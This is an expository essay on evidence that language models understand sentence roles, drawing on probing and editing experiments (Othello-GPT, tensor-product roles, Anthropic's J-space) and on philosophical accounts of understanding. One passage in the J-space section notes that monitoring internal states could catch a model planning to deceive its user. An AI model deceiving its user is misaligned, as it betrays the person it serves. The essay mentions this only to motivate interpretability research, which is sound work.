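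Suppose it is black's turn, and in the second row A2 is black, B2 and C2 are white, and D2 is empty. Black can play D2 because that encloses the two white discs. Li and colleagues would adjust the model's internal state until the probe classified A2 as white, then repeat the change at the later layers, which might otherwise restore the old value. The list of moves is still the same, but on the edited board D2 no longer encloses anything in that row. A model that uses the board should stop predicting D2, unless another line makes it legal.

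The model's predictions did change in this way. Compared with the legal moves on the edited boards, they contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. A second set of tests used edited boards that can't arise in any legal game, so the model can't have memorised what follows them. In these tests, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the linear probes had failed. The model's state encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc's color is the product of this property and whose turn it is, with each coded as 1 or −1, and a linear probe can't multiply two properties together. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white were highly accurate. Nanda and colleagues could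 then change how the model represented a disc by adding a single vector to its state, which changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier method.

Evidence that language models encode the Othello board extends beyond Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. It does strengthen the case that many models encode the board, but it doesn't show that all seven use that encoding to choose their moves.

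In 2024, researchers examined Othello-GPT's neurons and argued that it has no single procedure for updating the board. It seems to combine many local rules, each covering a few squares. For example, one rule might turn B2 black whenever black plays D2 and already holds A2. This argument is about how the model works out the board, so it is compatible with the earlier evidence that editing the model's internal board changes its moves. It does affect how far the model can be trusted in unfamiliar positions, because the model could be right in millions of games and still go wrong where its local rules leave a gap.

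### Words stored with their roles

A square on a board stays in the same place, but the lawyer can be the agent in one sentence and the patient in the next. Adding up the word vectors would lose this difference, as averaging them did in Fodor and colleagues' comparison with brains.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one possible solution to this problem. They propose that networks combine each word with its role using the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector.

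Suppose "lawyer" is (2, 1), "author" is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). The lawyer as agent gives a grid with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the author as patient gives one with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). The two grids add up to one with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). If the roles are reversed, the rows of the total are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Adding the two word vectors alone would give (3, 4) in both cases.

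The full proposal, with f for words, r for roles and ⊗ for the tensor product, is

state ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the grid into the network's own format. To test it, McCoy and colleagues chose a list of roles, then trained an equation of this form to imitate the network's states. They replaced the real states with the imitations and checked whether the network still gave correct answers.

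Their most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. When the roles were designed for each task, the model's accuracy was almost the same with the imitations as with the original states. The largest difference was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

Researchers can also use the equation to edit a state. If the input is "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object, then add the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the subject. Because later tokens also carry traces of the word, the researchers make matching changes to those tokens and at every layer. GPT-OSS should then behave as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective had the predicted effect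 98% of the time, moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%, and moving a relative clause 95.8%. Across 31 types of edit in the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, the average was 90.3%.

These edits might move a word to a new place in the word order without touching the structure of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs like the following:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
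- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place but give it different roles. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. For this kind of pair, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. But for some relative clauses, the wrong edit still worked 39% or 61% of the time, so word order probably has some influence.

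Another possibility is that the network has a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the equation's training data. For instance, the data might include "scientist" in other roles and other words as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. If the combinations were unrelated, the equation could match words to roles only by chance in a sentence with three omitted combinations, and would be right one time in six (3!). Its accuracy was substantially higher on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, so the network seems to build most of these combinations in a regular way.

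This is good evidence for part of the claim about who did what to whom, because GPT-OSS's output followed the edited structure. But McCoy and colleagues' roles are grammatical. The lawyer is the subject of both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer was saved by the author", but is the agent in the first and the patient in the second. Their tasks also asked the model to rewrite sentences, which it might do by rearranging grammatical parts. A more direct test would be to calculate the vectors for agent and patient from active sentences, use them to reverse the roles in passive ones, and ask the model "Who saved someone?"

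### Replacing Spanish with French

McCoy and colleagues started from a theory of how networks store structure. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an internal state would affect the tokens the model produces then or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, because in any one prompt a state might lead to the word "French" by accident. The result is a direction for each token at each layer. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Together they make up a part of the model's state that the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the internal states.

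To swap two concepts, researchers measure the model's internal state along each concept's direction and exchange the two values. If the state measures 5 along "Spanish" and 1 along "French", the edit sets "Spanish" to 1 and "French" to 5 and leaves the rest of the state alone.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and the researchers made this swap. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

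One edit changed three answers, each as the meaning of "French" predicts. That is hard to explain if the edit merely made the token "French" more likely, since "Bonjour" and "franc" are different words. The model still continued the text in Spanish, so it must also use information about the language from outside the edited part of its state. Whether a state controls the output therefore depends on which output is tested, and a tester who asked only for a continuation would have concluded that the edited state did nothing.

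Another experiment showed the same split. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction at early layers of the J-space, Claude could still name France almost as well, but when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often. More generally, when they suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and parse its input but struggled with complex reasoning.

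Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in their theory is a brain system that makes selected information available for speech, reasoning and planning. They call the discovery a landmark, but they aren't detached observers, since Anthropic invited their response and their theory inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method has some outside support. Dawlah and colleagues note that another team found similar results with the lens in Qwen3.6-27B.

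### Who did what to whom in the J-space

The J-space could contain "lawyer", "author" and "save" without recording who saved whom. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether it records such roles, and Dawlah and colleagues investigated this in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. The answer matters for monitoring a model through its J-space, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model.

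The 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in reading roles, mentioned earlier, came from probing the full internal state at the end of a sentence, for pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, that the probe had seen in training. A probe of the J-space was right only 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 59% to 64% for a random part of the state of the same size. When a probe read the full state at the noun itself and was tested on a new pair, it also scored only 59% to 64%, so this probe hadn't found a role signal that worked well across different pairs of people.

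The interventions had mixed results. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at the noun and asked questions about roles, such as "Who treated someone?" In the larger Gemma model, accuracy on these questions fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a question about the participants' professions stayed at 92%. Removing a random part of the same size caused almost no role-specific damage. They found no clear role-specific damage in the other two models.

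Another experiment pushed the internal state along a direction meant to make a participant seem more like the agent. In the two Gemma models, this could raise or lower the probability of naming that person. But its effect on the difference between sentences where the person was the agent and sentences where they were the patient was no larger than that of a push for someone who wasn't in the sentence.

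This second result is weak evidence that the J-space lacks roles, because the edits may not have worked properly. To check the edits, Dawlah and colleagues replaced one person with another in the J-space, such as "doctor" with "nurse". This should have made the model more likely to name the nurse, but the probability changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, far below the five points they had required in advance. The findings are compatible with McCoy and colleagues' results, since a model can use roles that lie mostly outside the J-space.

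### When an edit misleads

An edit can push a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. The output may then change because the network is malfunctioning, which reveals very little about how it normally works. Patching has this problem even though ordinary inputs produce the states it uses, because it mixes states from two sentences. After one patch, some parts of the network may record that the lawyer saved the author while others still record the reverse.

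Large edits increase the risk. In one test, Dawlah and colleagues made the push four times as strong, and its effect on the difference between the two kinds of sentence grew more than tenfold, from −0.013 to −0.181. The effect of pushing for an absent person grew about as much, from −0.016 to −0.216. Without this comparison, the larger effect of the real push might look like greater control over the roles.

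To check that an edit didn't change the answer merely by damaging the network, a tester can predict the new answer in advance, since damage is unlikely to turn "peseta" into "franc". The tester can also use the smallest edit that works, compare it with others of the same size, and check that unrelated abilities survive. Even an edit that passes these checks might switch on a route from state to output that the network never uses for normal inputs. It would then show that the state *can* control the answer, but not that it usually does.

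An edit that has no effect can also mislead. Suppose a network stores the agent in two places and answers "lawyer" if either indicates the lawyer. Erasing one copy would not change the answer, so a tester who erased the copies one at a time would conclude that the network used neither. The tester would have to erase both to see that the network relied on them. The Spanish passage shows a similar problem, because the model kept information about the language outside the part that the researchers changed.

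### Matching any algorithm to any network

Beyond showing that one state matters, researchers often want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as "find the agent, then name it". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory meant to keep such explanations from being "just-so" stories. Roughly, the researcher maps the network's states to the algorithm's steps. If changing a state always has the same effect as changing the corresponding step, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

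*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any algorithm to any neural network. A match may therefore come from the map rather than the network.

An untrained network illustrates the idea behind the proof. If the network gives every sentence a different internal state, a researcher can build a map that lists the states and labels each with what the algorithm would have computed for that sentence. To imitate a change in the algorithm, the researcher uses the map to pick a state that happens to produce the required output. The map is a lookup table like Block's, but it is outside the machine.

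Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice, using a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a sufficiently flexible map, edits to language models with random parameters had the effect predicted by the algorithm 100% of the time, even though the models had learned nothing. The method also worked on small trained models that couldn't do the task.

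Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, because they are too simple to contain the algorithm. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They did find that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so the map's complexity may itself be informative.

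This makes some of the earlier results more convincing than others. The first Othello edits relied on a non-linear probe, but Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one vector, a simpler method that is much less able to supply the board state. McCoy and colleagues' equation has a fixed form and was tested on combinations that weren't used to fit it. For a new study, a tester can run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the edits succeed there too, their success with the trained network is no evidence that it uses the algorithm.

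### What an edited state is about

Yetman's account of representation requires that a system use information in a way that fits its content. A probe does not show this, but a successful intervention can. If changing which person a network's internal state marks as the agent makes the network name the other person, across new sentences and different wordings, its answers depend on who did what to whom. A critic could still call this imitation, but would have to explain what imitation means for a system whose answers depend on its internal encoding of those roles.

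The intervention doesn't show what the states refer to. A game with 64 lamps could follow the rules of Othello, with each move turning on a lamp and lamps changing between red and blue. Its move lists would look exactly like Othello's, and a network trained on them could have exactly the same states. Every edit would work equally well whether we described it as flipping a disc or changing a lamp's colour. Mandelkern and Linzen would decide between discs and lamps by looking at where the moves came from, and Coelho Mollo and Millière by looking at what the training selected the states to do. Piantadosi and Hill might say that the shared structure already gives the states most of their meaning.

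Experience is even harder to test for by editing states. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has any. Dehaene and Naccache think that to be conscious of something is for it to enter a global workspace, so they consider the J-space directly relevant. They find many of the ingredients of consciousness in Claude, but stress that it lacks a body, lasting memories of events, and activity that continues without input. Masi thinks meaning requires experience, so he could accept every result of the swap from Spanish to French and still deny that "French" meant anything to the model. Changing what the model reports about itself wouldn't help decide between these views. If an edit made it say that it was in pain, researchers would know that the state controlled the report, but not whether the model felt any pain.

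## Weighing mixed results

Tests may give conflicting results. For example, a model might correctly answer new questions about who saved whom, and a probe might find the agent in its internal states, yet editing those states might leave the answers unchanged. To reach a verdict, the assessor has to decide how much each result counts for or against the claim.

### Combining three tests

Take the claim that a model answers "Who saved someone?" by working out the roles in the sentence, and not from some cue in the wording. A result supports this claim if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much likelier:

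likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes a test of minimal pairs and rewordings | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| A probe reads the agent from an internal state | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Editing that state changes the answer as predicted | 60% | 15% | 4 |

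The probe has the lowest ratio because a network can record the roles and still answer by word order.

Suppose the assessor starts with even odds, 1 to 1. If the tests are independent, each result multiplies the odds by its ratio, which gives 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 4, or 18 to 1, a probability of 18/19 (about 95%). Independence here means that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the others.

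These tests probably aren't independent. If editing a state changes the answer as predicted, the state almost certainly carries the roles, so a successful probe of the same state may add nothing. Without the probe, the odds are 12 to 1, or about 92%. Overlap between the other two tests would matter more. If both used the same few sentence patterns, a patched rule that fits those patterns could produce both results. If that lowered the intervention's ratio from 4 to 2, the odds would be 6 to 1, or about 86%. The starting odds matter even more. Someone who began at 1 to 9 would reach only 2 to 1, or 67%, even with all three ratios at their original values.

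A failed test has its own ratio. For the probe it is 0.1/0.4, which divides the odds by four, so in this example failure counts for more than success. A failed intervention counts for less than a successful one, because an edit can easily miss a second copy of the information. Its ratio is 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47. If the model passes the behavioural test and the probe succeeds but the intervention fails, the odds are 3 × 1.5 × 0.47, or about 2.1 to 1. That is a probability of 68%, which doesn't settle the question.

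How much a failure counts depends on how sensitive the test is. Probing only the hidden units of the models that Denning and colleagues studied would have missed the roles that some attention heads captured. If a probe succeeded 45% of the time when the claim was true and 30% when it was false, a success would multiply the odds of the claim by 1.5, but a failure would lower them by only about a fifth.

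Assessors can estimate some of these numbers by experiment. They could train 20 small networks to answer by word order and run the same edits on them. If three of the networks responded as predicted, 15% would be a reasonable estimate for that shortcut. However, a large language model might use shortcuts that nobody thought to test this way.

### Requirements that the tests don't reach

The 95% applies to an assessor who thinks that working out the roles is enough for understanding them. Suppose a second assessor also requires consciousness. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is conscious, and she doesn't expect consciousness to affect the three tests' results. Her probability that the model understands is 50% × 2%, or 1%, before testing. Afterwards it is 95% × 2%, or 1.9%, and no result from these tests could raise it above 2%.

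A third assessor's definition of understanding requires a metabolism, which everyone agrees the model lacks. His odds therefore start at 0 to 1, and multiplying them by 18 still gives zero. He is applying his definition correctly, so anyone who wants to change his mind has to argue about the definition.

An assessor who can't choose between the first two definitions might average the results and report 48%. Almost all the doubt in that figure is about what "understand" means, though it looks like doubt about the model. Reporting both figures, each with its definition, is more informative.

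### Three levels of understanding

An assessor can also say what kind of understanding the evidence supports, instead of giving a single yes or no. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it, each with its own kind of internal evidence.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a state that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they amplified the state to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

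State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve tracking facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does with the board.

Principled understanding replaces separate cases with one procedure that covers them all. The clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training sums and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

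The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. The number 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, and adding 71 turns it another 71/113, ending at the same place as 13. On this circle, 12 and 14 are so close to 13 that the network could confuse them, so it also used circles with larger steps. If each step is 40/113 of a turn, for example, 12 and 13 are about 127 degrees apart. By combining five circles, the network could single out the right answer.

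The evidence for the claim about roles could support one kind of understanding without supporting another. A model has state-of-the-world understanding of the sentence about the lawyer if it represents the lawyer as the one who did the saving. It has principled understanding if it uses one procedure to find the agent across different verbs and wordings.

Beckmann and Queloz think each model contains a "motley mix" of good mechanisms and shortcuts working in parallel, so they don't place a whole model at one level. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In another study, researchers removed parameters that mattered for only a few kinds of input. The model got worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

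The main objection is that labels such as "principled understanding" can suggest more than the evidence supports. Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both then receive reports about which places are connected in a new environment. One uses them to draw a new map, while the other keeps its old one. The two systems would give the same answer to every question about the old map, so no test of that map could show which of them can make a new one.

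Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction between "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed, and "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle when a problem requires it. Wu's objection therefore limits what we can infer from the mechanisms but doesn't cast doubt on them. A tester could investigate fluid understanding by inventing a language in which "ka" marks the agent, giving the model a few examples, and asking about new sentences. A model that failed might still understand roles in English.

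### Four conditions and a fractured result

The philosopher David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes conditions that a system can meet to different degrees. A system understands a property of something insofar as:

- it contains an adequate model of some aspect of that thing;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
- stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model to the thing;
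- the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

If the property is who did what to whom, the bridge principles include how the program splits sentences into tokens and the rule for reading its reply as an answer. A researcher's probe is evidence about the model inside the system, but it doesn't help the system meet the last condition, because the system has to produce the answer itself.

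Freeborn suggests two signs that a system hasn't just memorised. Its answers should survive changes that don't affect the property, as in a rewording test, and its model should compress the data. A hypothesis H compresses data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of the shortest description in bits. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 sentences each have two equally likely agents. Listing the right answers takes 1,000 bits. If a rule takes 200 bits to state and gets all but ten sentences right, identifying those ten takes about another 78 bits, so the rule is a large saving. A lookup table would need one more bit for every new sentence.

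Freeborn concludes that neural networks often have real understanding, but that it is usually "fractured", made up of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. He thinks training tends to produce such patchworks first, and exerts little pressure to replace them once errors are low. The modular addition network learned a general procedure partly because its training also penalised large parameters.

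The main objection to this account is that its conditions may be too easy to meet. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network learns the shape of a doughnut from values at separate points in space. Fixed software then extracts the surface and counts its holes, and Freeborn credits the whole system with understanding that the doughnut has one hole. But the software does the counting, and his footnotes are inconsistent about whether part of that software belongs to the system or is only the investigator's tool. Almost any network could meet the last condition if we counted enough helpful software as part of the system.

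Freeborn tries to prevent this by requiring that such software be fixed in advance and run automatically. He describes the account as deliberately thin and leaves causal understanding for later work. It could still serve as a minimum that others add to. But he hasn't yet applied it to language models in general. He says researchers should first ask whether a model understands language, and then whether this gives it an understanding of the world. The claim about roles belongs mostly to the first question.

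### Whether a patchwork can understand

A patchwork of unrelated rules makes it harder to predict what a system will do next. A model's success with "saved" is good evidence about "thanked" if one procedure handles both verbs, but no evidence if the model has an unrelated rule for each. Freeborn borrows the word "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis for theories whose parts do not support each other in this way.

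People use rules of thumb too. A hurried reader of "The dog was bitten by the man" may think the dog did the biting, because dogs usually do. We wouldn't conclude that this reader doesn't understand the passive. Freeborn thinks much of human understanding is probably piecemeal, as when a physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) left open how closely models' shortcuts resemble people's.

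Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison but say people differ in that they can override their rules of thumb and look for simpler principles. The hurried reader will probably notice her mistake if you ask her to look again. Models that write out their reasoning may also be able to do this, which is worth testing. The tester should question right answers as often as wrong ones, since a model might change any answer when someone doubts it.

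*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) criticises "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A model with a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) defends patchworks of mechanisms more strongly. It compares a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors have relevant expertise and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury still has to return one verdict. Queloz and Beckmann reject the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken, whereas having several mechanisms can make a model more accurate and robust. On their account, understanding requires sound mechanisms that the model uses reliably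 in the right cases and that control its output.

One objection is that human brains also contain many competing processes. One reply is that, in people, the abilities that come with understanding usually go together, so someone who can explain something can generally also make predictions about it. Inferring one ability from another is much less safe with language models.

Whether a patchwork counts against the claim about roles therefore depends on how it affects the model's answers. Suppose one model has five overlapping ways to find the agent, and they nearly always agree on the right answer. This is no reason to deny that the model understands roles, and the overlap may even help if one method fails. Suppose another model has a single excellent method, but a shortcut based on plausibility overrides it for "The patient treated the doctor". Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found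 this pattern in logical arguments, where mechanisms that responded to an argument's content overrode one that correctly followed its form. The second model may understand the roles in some sense, but its errors count against a claim that covers unlikely events.

### How experts divide

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, found language researchers split almost evenly, 51% to 49% according to The Decoder. It asked whether a model like GPT-3 could understand language given enough data and computing power, so someone could say yes and still think that no existing model did. The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

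Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they concluded that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's. This may partly explain the even split, because researchers with the same view of the models could have answered differently if they defined understanding differently.

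*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers and found that 29% considered current language systems intelligent. Support hasn't necessarily fallen from the earlier survey's 51%, because that survey asked about understanding instead of intelligence, and about possible systems instead of existing ones.

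Individual researchers' recent positions are more informative because they come with reasons. Beckmann and Queloz, like Freeborn, think networks have some forms of understanding, while Masi, Krzanowski, and Mancoridis and colleagues are more sceptical. More consistent answers from models could weaken Mancoridis and colleagues' argument, but would do little to persuade Masi, who thinks understanding requires experience, or Krzanowski, who thinks it requires a commitment to truth.

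Queloz and Beckmann argue that whether a model understands matters even when its outputs are useful, which some people deny. They give the example of a doctor who asks a model about an unusual case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. She needs to know whether the answer depends on how the disease works or on familiar medical phrases. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help her, because it does that whether the diagnosis is right or absurd. Nor can she tell from a 95% score on a medical benchmark whether this case is one of the other 5%. Queloz and Beckmann argue that any vocabulary that separates answers based on the disease from answers based on familiar phrases brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

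They make a good case that the doctor needs the distinction, but she may be able to draw it without the word "understanding". Masi could agree that the model reliably tracks the causes of the disease and still reserve that word for beings with experiences. The doctor would have the same reasons to trust the diagnosis whether or not she said the model understood the disease.
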